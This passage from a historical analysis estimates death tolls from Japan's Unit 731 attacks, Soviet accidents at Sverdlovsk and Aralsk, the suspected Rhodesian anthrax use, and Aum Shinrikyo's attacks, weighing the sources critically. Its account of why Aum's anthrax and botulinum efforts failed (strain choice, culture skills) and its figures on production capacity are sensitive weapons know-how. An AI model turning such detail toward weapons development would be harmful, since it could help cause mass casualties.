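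The documented figure is 850 deaths up to July 1943. Tsuneishi compiled it from a 1947 report to the US occupation authorities and a list of specimens that a Unit 731 pathologist had taken back to Japan. He counts each specimen as one death. Plague accounts for 246 of the deaths, cholera for 135, epidemic hemorrhagic fever for 101 and tuberculosis for 82.

This count is partial because it stops two years before the end of the war and omits the people killed in bomb tests at the unit's field site. It also includes some deaths that may not belong in a count of biological killing. Sixty-six of the plague specimens came from an epidemic in Shinkyo, the Manchurian capital now called Changchun, so some of these people may have been ordinary patients. The list also has 30 entries under "suicide" and 16 under "mustard gas".

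Most specialists accept a figure of about 3,000 deaths at Pingfan over the whole war. It probably comes from the Soviet Union's 1949 trial of twelve captured members of the Japanese forces at Khabarovsk. Johnson uses testimony from the trial to put the number killed at 500 to 600 a year, and 600 a year for five years is 3,000. The testimony should be treated with caution because the defendants were prisoners of a government that wanted to embarrass the United States. But the rate is compatible with the documents. It implies that roughly 2,000 people died at Pingfan between its opening in 1939 and July 1943. The pathologist's list would then cover fewer than half of them, which is plausible if the unit did not preserve tissue from every body.

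The American historian Sheldon Harris estimated in *Factories of Death* that the network killed at least 12,000 prisoners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Faustian Deals, ‘Factories of Death’ in WWII*. His estimate should exceed 3,000 because it covers other sites as well as Pingfan, but 12,000 is better treated as a high estimate than as a minimum. If 3,000 people died at Pingfan, the other sites would have to account for 9,000 deaths, three times as many, with about half of the network's staff. Tsuneishi also found that only Unit 731 and the Nanjing unit experimented on people systematically.

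### The attacks on Ningbo and Changde

The network first used germs in battle in August 1939, during border fighting with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan. Its men contaminated a river that supplied Soviet troops with water. Tsuneishi thinks few Soviet soldiers fell ill, because the bacteria did not stay infectious in the river. The only death he reports is that of a Japanese soldier who spilled contaminated liquid on himself and died of typhoid.

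Attacks on Chinese cities began in 1940. On 27 October, Japanese bombers dropped plague-infected fleas on the centre of Ningbo, a port south of Shanghai. The first death came on 30 October, and 37 people had died by 3 November, when doctors identified the disease as plague. The authorities had already sealed off the infected area, which slowed the epidemic, and the last two victims died on 2 December. Two local researchers traced the dead and published a list of 106 names in 1994.

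Other counts for Ningbo are close to this one. The preprint *Historical reconstruction of the community response, and related epidemiology* (2016) found 74 deaths among 78 patients. A fuller reconstruction found 112 deaths among 165 patients. Its lower death rate suggests that the first count missed people who recovered. The preprint also records that seven whole families died. Few other attacks in this report have such a reliable death toll.

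Chinese officials learned quickly from Ningbo. When three Japanese aircraft dropped suspicious granules on the city of Jinhua a month later, local hospital staff examined them and found what looked like plague bacteria, but no outbreak followed. In November 1941 the Japanese attacked Changde, in Hunan province. Tsuneishi writes that Chinese precautions kept casualties there in single digits.

Other figures for Changde are in the thousands. In a newspaper column, *Horrors of Japanese Unit 731's biowarfare cruelty persist*, Barenblatt (2025) says that more than 10,400 people died of plague. A local committee that began work in the 1990s compiled a list of 7,643 dead by interviewing families in the city and surrounding countryside. Tsuneishi's figure is probably too low, because it seems to cover only the first cases that doctors identified, and plague can reach villages months later, where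 nobody tests the dead. The committee's list is liable to overcount, because relatives were describing deaths from more than fifty years before. A fever with swollen glands in 1942 might have been plague from the attack, plague from another source or a different disease.

### What Kaneko's figures measure

Some writers cite a Japanese military document as proof that the attacks killed far more people than the Chinese counted. The document is a paper by Kaneko Junichi, an army doctor in the Ishii network, and formed part of his doctoral thesis at the University of Tokyo. It lists six sets of attacks with plague fleas, at Nong'an, Quxian, Ningbo, Changde and, in 1942, around Guangxin. Historians found the list so late because the thesis was one of several that were not subject to the normal requirement to publish.

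The figure of 1,554 deaths that writers often quote for Ningbo comes from this paper. It combines 104 "first-round" victims with 1,450 "second-round" victims. Tsuneishi's lecture gives totals for all the attacks of 695 in the first round and 25,251 in the second, or nearly 26,000 people. The Chinese estimates in a column of remarks beside these totals add up to only 648.

Kaneko estimated his figures rather than counting bodies. His paper's title describes a method for roughly calculating the effect of the fleas, and he wrote it in December 1943 to show how well the weapon worked. About six months later, the army sent a team to use plague fleas against American forces on Saipan, but the attack failed and the team never returned. Kaneko's figures were therefore part of an argument for using the weapon again, which his organization wanted to do. They may also include people who fell ill and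 recovered.

Kaneko's second-round figures are doubtful. His first-round total of 695 is close to the Chinese total of 648, and his 104 for Ningbo almost matches the 106 names. But he calculated that the spread of the disease produced a further 1,450 victims at Ningbo, and nobody who investigated the outbreak found close to that many. The quarantine worked, and the epidemic ended within six weeks. The investigators could have missed deaths outside the city, but for Kaneko's figure to be right, they must have missed more than nine in ten victims.

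Scholars disagree on how to use the thesis. Matsumura (2013) used it with another by the head of Unit 731's plague section in *731 ブタイ ニ ヨル サイキンセン ト センジ・センゴ イガク*, a study of the unit's germ warfare and the medical profession. Matsumura concluded that Japanese forces spread infected fleas in more than ten places in China between 1940 and 1942 and that many people died. Tsuneishi accepts that the attacks happened but regards the calculation as advertising. The thesis is excellent evidence for where and when the army attacked, but poor evidence for how many people died.

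The attacks certainly caused some deaths through secondary spread. Plague spread from Quxian to the city of Yiwu in 1941 and then to nearby villages. In one village, Chongshan, it killed about 400 people in late 1942, roughly a third of the inhabitants. In 2002 the Tokyo District Court accepted this chain of infection and found that Japanese units had used biological weapons in China, but it rejected the victims' claim for compensation. The Japanese government had declined to contest the facts, so nobody challenged the plaintiffs' death tolls in court.

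### The Zhejiang campaign

In 1942 the Japanese army tried to use disease on a much larger scale. American aircraft had bombed Japan in April and flown on towards airfields in eastern China, so the army invaded Zhejiang province and neighbouring Jiangxi to destroy the airfields. Tsuneishi dates the campaign from April, and Meiji University from May. The army planned to contaminate the area as it withdrew, so that Chinese troops could not safely follow. But its units coordinated poorly, and Japanese soldiers entered areas their own side had already contaminated.

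More than 10,000 of these soldiers reportedly fell ill and more than 1,700 died, mostly of cholera. Both figures come from a single Japanese medic, whom American forces captured at the end of 1944. He told his interrogators that he had seen the statistics at the headquarters of the Nanjing unit, and that he believed the true toll was considerably higher because officers habitually reduced embarrassing numbers. He was reporting documents he had read rather than rumours, which makes his account more credible, but nobody has found the documents.

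If the medic was right, the campaign killed more Japanese soldiers than the total number of Chinese victims that Kaneko's table lists from Chinese sources. The soldiers' deaths should count towards the toll of biological warfare, because the army released the germs deliberately, even though it did not mean to infect its own men. The deaths also raised doubts about the whole project. Ishii had designed a water filter to protect Japanese troops from cholera and other intestinal diseases, but Tsuneishi argues in his lecture that the Zhejiang campaign showed the filter could not protect them.

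Nobody has a reliable count of the Chinese who died in the same area. Villagers drank the same contaminated water and had no army hospitals, so they may well have died in greater numbers than the soldiers. Barenblatt puts deaths from plague and cholera in Zhejiang that year at more than 50,000, but does not explain how anyone arrived at that figure.

### Which epidemics did Japan cause?

The totals in the hundreds of thousands come mainly from two cholera epidemics. Barenblatt says Japanese attacks caused 210,000 deaths in Yunnan province in 1942 and 200,000 in Shandong province in 1943, which together make up more than four-fifths of the roughly 490,000 deaths he itemizes. The rest are his figures for Zhejiang and Changde and more than 20,000 plague deaths in Inner Mongolia. He also says that hundreds of thousands of others died in attacks elsewhere.

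The evidence that attacks caused these two epidemics is thin. Barenblatt describes Japanese aircraft dropping cholera bombs on Baoshan in Yunnan in May 1942, after other troops had poisoned its water. The previous day, ordinary bombing had killed some 10,000 people and driven survivors into the countryside. Refugees were also arriving from Burma, which Japan had just invaded. Cholera spreads easily among displaced people without clean water, so a large epidemic could have started without any attack. Even if an attack introduced the disease, it is unclear how many of the later deaths would have happened anyway.

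Tsuneishi's list of places the Ishii network attacked includes neither Yunnan nor Shandong. He also says in his lecture that the network used essentially only plague as a weapon, with hardly any cholera. That is hard to reconcile with his own account of Zhejiang, where cholera killed most of the soldiers, so his list may be incomplete. But the list is still a reason to ask for direct evidence of an attack before attributing 200,000 deaths to it.

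Plague raises the same problem in Manchuria, where it occurred naturally. An epidemic killed about 60,000 people in 1910 and 1911, long before Unit 731 existed. In 1940 plague broke out in Shinkyo and the nearby town of Nong'an, and the army sent Unit 731 to control it. *「シンキョウ・ノウアン ペスト リュウコウ」 (1940ネン) ト 731ブタイ (ジョウ)* examines what the unit learned from that epidemic's dead and sick. Yet Kaneko's paper lists Nong'an as a place that the Japanese attacked with plague fleas the same year. The unit may have caused the epidemic that it was officially fighting, or it may have released fleas where plague was already spreading. Historians could therefore attribute anywhere from none to all of the deaths to biological warfare.

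Harris's total raises a similar difficulty because its reported parts do not obviously add up to it. The Los Angeles Times reports that he put deaths from the whole program in the hundreds of thousands. The deaths it describes are those of at least 12,000 prisoners and "tens of thousands" of people killed in field tests and in epidemics in Manchuria during and after the war. Including the postwar epidemics is reasonable if infected animals from the abandoned laboratories started them, but a plague outbreak near a former laboratory is not enough to prove that they did.

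Better records might have settled some of these questions, but the Japanese destroyed most of theirs. The United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in return for their data, and Johnson notes that American investigators then stopped looking into the crimes. A trial would have let prosecutors question the men who planned the attacks while their memories were fresh and compare their answers with Chinese medical reports.

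### Which range does the evidence support?

Tsuneishi considers the attacks on cities military failures. Heavy bombers made a dangerous low-level run over Ningbo and killed about as many people as an ordinary raid might have. In February 1941 Ishii told his superior that spreading disease deliberately was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". After Zhejiang, the army's general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons.

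A weapon that fails militarily can still kill many people. Generals wanted to disable enemy troops at a chosen time and place. They would have gained little from an epidemic that killed villagers a year later, and might not even have heard about it. Ishii's remark also came before the attack on Changde and the Zhejiang campaign. Tsuneishi's argument is therefore better evidence of how useful the weapon was than of how many people it killed.

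Kaneko's calculation is stronger evidence against the highest claims. He worked inside the network, knew where it had attacked, and wanted to make the fleas look effective, yet he calculated fewer than 26,000 victims. If plague attacks had killed 100,000 people and the Japanese had known it, he would have had a strong reason to include them. This argument does not apply to cholera, which his paper did not cover, or to deaths that the Japanese never learned of.

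The table below uses the accepted Pingfan figure as the low estimate for prisoners and Harris's figure as the high one. For the attacks, the low estimate is the Chinese total in Kaneko's paper and the high one is Kaneko's own total. The low estimate leaves out the Japanese soldiers because only one witness reported their deaths.

| Victims | Low | High | Highest itemized claim | Quality of the count |
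|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners killed in experiments | 3,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 | Poor; 850 deaths documented |
| Chinese victims of attacks and later epidemics | 650 | 26,000 | 490,000 | Good for Ningbo, very poor elsewhere |
| Japanese soldiers in Zhejiang | 0 | 1,700 | 1,700 | One witness |
| Total, rounded | 4,000 | 40,000 | 510,000 | |

The true figure is more likely in the lower half of the range from 4,000 to 40,000, because most of the high total comes from Kaneko's second-round estimates, and the one for Ningbo was far too large. Even if the whole Changde list is accurate, adding it to the low estimate gives only about 11,000 deaths. The main reason to think the toll could exceed 40,000 is that the army contaminated inhabited countryside in Zhejiang, where nobody counted the civilian dead.

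## What harm did the Soviet and other post-1945 biological programs cause?

Soviet troops overran the headquarters of Unit 731 in August 1945 and captured some of its scientists. Information from these prisoners helped persuade Soviet leaders to expand their biological weapons program, which became the largest in the world. Yet researchers have traced fewer than 100 deaths to the program, all accidental. Most occurred in one city in the spring of 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant. As far as anyone knows, other governments' programs after 1945 killed even fewer people, unless Rhodesia deliberately spread anthrax during its civil war.

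### The two arms of the Soviet program

The Soviet program began in 1928, when a secret decree ordered the armed forces to develop biological weapons and defenses against them. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that disease had caused more Russian casualties than weapons had in three successive wars. By 1960 the Ministry of Defense had three main institutes. The one at Kirov led the research, the one at Zagorsk worked on viruses, including smallpox, and the one at Sverdlovsk produced germs in bulk. The military tested its weapons on animals on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea.

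The second arm grew out of decisions made around 1971. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but Soviet leaders secretly chose to expand their program. Zilinskas attributes this decision mostly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the military could get it for him. General Yefim Smirnov had run the weapons program since the 1950s and wanted to save it from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Many Soviet officials also believed that the Americans had only pretended to stop. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists page on a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, the United States had encouraged that belief in the late 1960s with a deception campaign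 that falsely implied it had a clandestine program.

The new arm was Biopreparat, a network of about 40 research and production facilities that posed as a pharmaceutical enterprise. It did some real civilian work, but it reported to a directorate of the Ministry of Defense. Its scientists tried to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Other civilian bodies also took part, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover, alongside five military facilities.

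*The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) estimates that the Soviet program had about 60,000 staff in the late 1980s, including support staff. FAS estimates 25,000 to 32,000, plus about 10,000 in military laboratories. Even the lower estimate is more than three times the size of the Ishii network in 1939.

Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet program comes from people who worked for Biopreparat, including two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. These sources knew much less about the military institutes, which remain closed to foreign inspectors. An accident there that killed only a few soldiers or technicians could easily have stayed secret.

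### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Ministry of Defense, not Biopreparat, ran Compound 19, the site of the Sverdlovsk institute. Their roles are easy to confuse because, after the accident, the military moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Biopreparat ran the plant.

Anthrax spores escaped from the compound on Monday, 2 April 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reports that former Soviet program workers later said maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, and doctors did not identify the disease until 11 April. The military never told the local health authorities what they were dealing with. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might have saved more lives if they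 had known.

Officials told the public that the cause was infected meat. Posters warned people not to eat uninspected meat, which was confiscated at checkpoints on the roads into the city and burned. Police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people considered eligible. But fire brigades also washed the outsides of buildings and trees, which is hard to explain if the cause was infected meat.

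Reports reached the West that October, when a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt wrote of a germ accident and thousands of deaths. American analysts re-examined satellite images from the spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In 1980 the United States said publicly that it suspected the Soviet Union of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet news agency TASS replied that anthrax occurred naturally in the region and that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

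This story was plausible because anthrax had infected livestock around Sverdlovsk since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep had died of it that April. In 1988 Soviet physicians gave American scientists a detailed account of 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. The timing also seemed to support the Soviet account, because people had continued to fall ill for about six weeks, while experts believed that inhaled anthrax caused symptoms within two to six days. To explain the later cases, American analysts supposed that the leak had also infected cattle and that some people had caught the disease from beef.

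The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence, and he found the American case unconvincing. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped discredit another US accusation, that the Soviet Union's allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the tainted-meat explanation.

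Meselson changed his mind after investigating on site. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, became president of Russia and said in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team visited the city that June and again in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate families, and interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 people on the list (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994).

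They then mapped where each patient had probably been in the daytime during the first week of April. They could place 66 patients, including some survivors, and 60 of them fell within a narrow strip about 4 kilometers long, running south-southeast from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five reservists helped to fix the date because they lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes that began on 2 April at Compound 32, an army base inside the strip.

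Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the reports for the rest of April. Livestock had died in six villages farther out along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the compound. Bad meat would not explain why the victims lined up with the wind.

The autopsies supported the map, because they showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Earlier experiments on monkeys and other primates also resolved the problem with the timing by showing that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks and cause illness anywhere from two to about 90 days after exposure. It remains unclear why nobody under 24 is known to have caught inhalation anthrax in the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues could not say whether young people had been less exposed or less susceptible.

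The Russian general Valentin Yevstigneyev disputed these findings in a 1998 interview. He said that nobody on the base had fallen ill and that a single release would have killed all its victims within two or three days. But the compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19, and the primate experiments contradict his claim about the timing of deaths. He also said that foreign experts had found four different strains of anthrax. Four strains would be odd in a natural outbreak too, and a laboratory that handled several strains could have released them together.

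The amount that escaped is still in dispute. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which could have come from the kind of vaccine research the treaty allows. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, thought this absurdly low, and US intelligence analysts argued that the leak must have involved pounds of anthrax. Whatever the amount, Compound 19 does not look like a purely defensive laboratory, because Zilinskas and Alibek both describe it as a place that made anthrax in bulk.

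### How many people died at Sverdlovsk?

Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths. They started with the 68 names on the compensation list, removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man whose autopsy supported one. Wampler and Blanton say that at least 68 died, which matches the uncorrected list. Tucker and Zilinskas report at least 85 dead and 150 injured but do not explain how they arrived at those numbers.

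The count of 66 could well be too low. The compensation list came from the files of the KGB, which had a record of concealing what happened. Hospital lists show two deaths missing from the compensation list, though these people may have died of something else. The investigators also did not interview anyone in Compound 19, where about 5,000 people lived close to the source and where the army could have dealt with its own sick and dead.

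There were probably not hundreds of hidden deaths, however. Interviews at Compound 32 indicated that everyone living there who died of anthrax was on the list. The researchers also found 61 of the 68 names on graves in the part of the cemetery set aside for victims, where only five other markers were illegible. A range of 66 to 85 deaths fits the evidence better than the early rumors of 1,000, which would require more than 900 bodies to have gone elsewhere.

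### Smallpox at Aralsk

In 1971, eight years before the Sverdlovsk leak, ten people caught smallpox in and around Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and three of them died. The Soviet Union had eliminated endemic smallpox in 1936 and had not had an imported outbreak for ten years. Smallpox, unlike anthrax, is contagious, so the outbreak could have grown much larger, but local officials stopped it with quarantine and mass vaccination.

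The Soviet government kept the outbreak secret, although an international agreement required it to report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO). In *Super-strain of smallpox suspected in unreported 1971 Soviet outbreak*, Zelicoff (2002) says that senior leaders, starting with the KGB chief Yuri Andropov, suppressed the news, possibly to protect the weapons program.

The first patient, a scientist on a research vessel, infected her brother when she returned to Aralsk. The doctors who contained the outbreak thought she might have caught smallpox while ashore at another port, or that the virus had come overland from Afghanistan, where it was still common. The Afghan route is hard to believe because the disease would have had to cross two Soviet republics without a reported case. Her ship may instead have sailed through a cloud from a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye.

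The best witness for a weapons test is Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general who had been a senior figure in the Soviet program. RFE/RL reported that in 2001 he told a Moscow newspaper that a smallpox test had killed civilians after a research boat came within 15 kilometers of the island. He gave no year for the test, and he is an imperfect witness because he had also helped write the Soviet account that blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on meat. His smallpox account is easier to believe because it embarrassed the military, which he had been defending over Sverdlovsk.

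Tucker and Zilinskas think a weapons test was probably the source. Rigdon and Fricker describe the evidence that the first patient caught smallpox from a test as circumstantial, which is fair because nobody has published a record of a test on the right day. Zilinskas later dated the outbreak to 1972 and reported five deaths. The official report is the better source for the figures because the officials who contained the outbreak wrote it at the time.

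Laboratory accidents killed a few other people. In 1988 Nikolay Ustinov, who worked at a Biopreparat virus center, pricked himself with a needle containing Marburg virus and died. In the United States, three workers at Fort Detrick, the center of the American program, died of infections between 1951 and 1964.

### Did Rhodesia spread anthrax?

From late 1978 to 1980, anthrax infected more than 10,000 people in Rhodesia and killed 182, according to the usually cited figures. The disease had been rare there before. Most patients had the skin form, which people catch by handling infected animals and which seldom kills. The white-minority government was fighting guerrillas at the time and was also poisoning them.

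In 1992 the physician Meryl Nass argued that the Rhodesian government might have spread anthrax deliberately. Cases appeared in widely separated districts, which is unusual for the disease, and mostly in areas where Black Rhodesians kept cattle rather than on white-owned farms. Killing the cattle would have made it harder for villagers to feed the guerrillas.

The war could also have produced this pattern without any attack. It had disrupted veterinary services in the same rural areas, while commercial farmers could still vaccinate their herds. Poor families would have been more likely to butcher a sick cow than waste it. If the accusation is true, Rhodesia killed more people with anthrax than the Soviet Union did. However, no published document records a release, so the deaths belong in a high estimate but not in a low one.

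### What the programs could have done

The Soviet Union had the means to cause far more harm than this. Wampler and Blanton report that Stepnogorsk alone could have produced an estimated 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. The program had also prepared plague, smallpox, tularemia and other diseases for use as weapons. Some former scientists suggested to Zilinskas that the military would have used contagious diseases against Americans who had survived a nuclear war, but they were guessing, because they had no access to the war plans.

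There is no good evidence that the Soviet Union used any of these weapons. Alibek suspected that Soviet forces had spread tularemia at Stalingrad in 1942, but wartime conditions could explain that epidemic. China and North Korea claimed in 1952 that American aircraft were dropping infected insects on them, but Soviet documents that surfaced in 1998 describe the evidence as faked. Iraq did not use its biological weapons either. Guillemin (2002), in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*, concludes that biological weapons have "almost no history of battlefield use", despite the size of several state programs.

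The low death toll is therefore mainly evidence that governments chose not to use these weapons, and only weak evidence of how well the weapons would have worked. Sverdlovsk is the nearest thing to a test on a city, but estimates of how much anthrax escaped differ by a factor of about 100,000, so we can't tell from it how effective the weapon was. If a few milligrams killed 66 people, a deliberate attack with many kilograms could have been catastrophic. If it took several pounds, the weapon was much less efficient, though still very dangerous in the quantities the Soviet Union could make.

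| Event | Low | High | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | 66 | 85 | Possible missing victims |
| Aralsk smallpox outbreak, 1971 | 0 | 3 | Whether a weapons test caused it |
| Soviet laboratory accident, 1988 | 1 | 1 | Other accidents may be secret |
| Fort Detrick infections, 1951–1964 | 3 | 3 | Little |
| Rhodesian anthrax epidemic, 1978–1980 | 0 | 182 | Whether anyone spread it deliberately |
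| Total | 70 | 274 | |

Only the Rhodesian deaths could be the result of deliberate use. Without them, the range is 70 to 92 deaths, all from accidents.

### The 1977 influenza and COVID-19

Two pandemics could make the accidental toll much larger, although neither involved a weapon. In 1977 an influenza virus that had disappeared twenty years earlier began to spread again in China and the Soviet Union. It was nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza normally changes from year to year, so the virus had probably been kept frozen. Many scientists suspect a vaccine trial that went wrong or an escape from a laboratory. A commonly cited estimate is 700,000 deaths worldwide. If a research accident caused them, the accidental total would rise from fewer than 100 to several hundred thousand, and state-run medical research would probably be responsible for most of it.

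The origin of COVID-19 is more contested. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said most of the available evidence favored spread from animals to people. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, however, because China had not shared the data it needed. The CIA had judged in January, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. US intelligence agencies had earlier concluded that nobody developed the virus as a weapon.

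Governments have reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19, and the WHO estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. If the virus came from a laboratory, accidental deaths would outnumber all the deliberate killings with chemical and biological agents since 1915, including those in the Nazi gas chambers. Because the virus's origin is unresolved, and the pandemic would add nothing to the accidental toll if it came from animals, both pandemics should be listed individually and left out of any total for weapons.

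### Allegations about current programs

In its 2025 report on compliance with arms control treaties, the US State Department said Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. It also raised concerns about China and Iran. The public version contains little of the underlying intelligence, so outsiders cannot check these findings.

The case against Russia rests partly on its secrecy. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet program had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, but Russian officials later went back to calling it purely defensive. Zilinskas thought it reasonable to assume that the military institutes had kept their pathogen collections and their instructions for making weapons. In 2024 *The Washington Post* published satellite images of new buildings at the old Zagorsk institute, some of which appeared to be high-security laboratories. Such laboratories can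 also be used for defensive research, so the images do not establish what Russia is doing inside them.

Russia denies having an offensive program and has continued to claim that the United States ran military biological laboratories in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine deny this. When Russia took the claim to the Security Council in 2022, the UN's disarmament chief said the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine.

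In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands said that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. They held the Russian state responsible, which Russia denies. If they are right, Navalny's death was a covert state killing with a toxin, like Georgi Markov's.

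## What did Aum Shinrikyo achieve with its chemical and biological programs?

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, ran the largest known biological weapons program outside any government and also built a plant to make nerve agent. As far as anyone knows, its biological attacks hurt nobody. Its chemical attacks killed 21 people by the end of 1996 and injured several thousand. Two more victims died of their injuries many years later.

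### A rich cult that the police left alone

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist born Chizuo Matsumoto, started Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He predicted an apocalypse. At first he taught that his followers could prevent it, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. According to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*, he also taught that death could elevate a person's spirit, which made killing a virtue.

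Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It also recruited heavily in Russia. Tucker puts its worldwide membership at about 50,000 and its assets at more than $1 billion, though other membership estimates are as low as 20,000. The money came from members' donations and businesses such as computer shops. The cult owned about two dozen properties in Japan, had offices in three other countries and bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. It spent millions of dollars on its weapons.

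Aum was good at attracting young scientists. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the chemical work, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because the cult's laboratories were better than his university's. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained as a veterinarian and then studied viruses as a graduate student. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle did most of the important work and also carried out the attacks.

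These people had killed before they made any weapons. In late 1988 a follower drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Early the next year cult members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of cult members, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Nakagawa took part. According to an interview that VICE published, he later said that he told Asahara how much the killings distressed him, and Asahara shut him in a small cell for a month with videos of Asahara's sermons. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for anyone to leave.

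The police did not solve the Sakamoto murders until 1995. Aum had gained legal recognition as a religious organization in 1989, and Japanese police were reluctant to investigate religious groups. According to a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), the police had evidence that the cult was producing chemical weapons but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

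Asahara seems to have decided on mass killing after the February 1990 parliamentary election. The cult spent millions of dollars on its candidates, who won hardly any votes.

### The biological program

Aum began with botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that causes paralysis. Asahara had once asked his followers to name the most potent poison, and one had suggested it. In 1990 the cult released large volumes of liquid near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice the releases.

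The cult had good reason to suspect that the liquid was harmless. Members had tested it on mice, which showed no effects, and a man who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned had no symptoms of poisoning. The cult still went on to make an estimated 450 tonnes.

In the autumn of 1990, the police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled both their chemical and biological facilities.

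The cult started again in 1992, this time with anthrax. In 1993 members released a liquid from the roof of one of their buildings in a residential part of Tokyo, and neighbors complained about the smell. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Some birds and pets reportedly died, though it isn't clear that the liquid killed them. Several cult members breathed it in and stayed well. Further attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin also failed.

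The most likely explanation for both failures is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Its anthrax was a strain used in vaccines. The cult had avoided the usual suppliers of bacteria because it feared that a purchase could be traced after an attack, and this limited which strains it could get.

It is odd that a group bent on mass murder sprayed a vaccine strain over a city. Some analysts have suggested a clerical mistake, a rehearsal or sabotage by a cult member. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy who led the most detailed study of Aum's weapons, thinks a contact at Endo's old university may have supplied the strain. Two important members said the cult knew it was a vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal. The police samples closely match a strain the university held, which fits Danzig's account of the source, but there is little evidence for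 the other claims. Bleek thinks making the strain lethal was almost certainly beyond the cult's abilities.

Endo's expertise was also in the wrong field, since he had studied viruses and both of the cult's chosen weapons depended on growing bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch of his study, which was published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Endo and his colleagues lacked that experience, and other bacteria contaminated what they grew.

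The way the cult was run also hurt its weapons programs. Asahara gave power and money to people he trusted, whether or not they understood the work, and they exaggerated their progress to please him. Keeping the programs within the inner circle protected their secrecy but excluded members who might have had better skills. These problems may explain why the cult kept releasing material that its own tests suggested was useless.

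Bleek argues that the program would probably have failed even with better strains. The cult would have had trouble growing them, its members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and its crude methods would have made few outsiders ill. Asahara, however, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### The chemical program and the attack on Matsumoto

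The chemical program went better than the biological one. Tsuchiya could make sarin by 1993. The cult first tried to use it late that year, in two attempts to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of another religious movement. Both failed, and the attackers poisoned one of their own men. Meanwhile, the cult was building a much larger plant at its compound near Mount Fuji, in a building disguised as a shrine.

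On the night of 27 June 1994, cult members released sarin in Matsumoto, in central Japan. They were trying to kill the judges in a property dispute involving the cult. The wind shifted and carried the gas into nearby homes. The judges survived, but seven other people died at the time and more than 500 were injured.

After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local resident who had called for help, and newspapers treated him as the culprit for months. His wife, Sumiko, suffered severe brain damage in the attack and died in 2008. In January 1995 Kyle Olson, an American weapons analyst, correctly concluded that terrorists had carried out the attack as a rehearsal. He predicted they would strike the Tokyo subway next.

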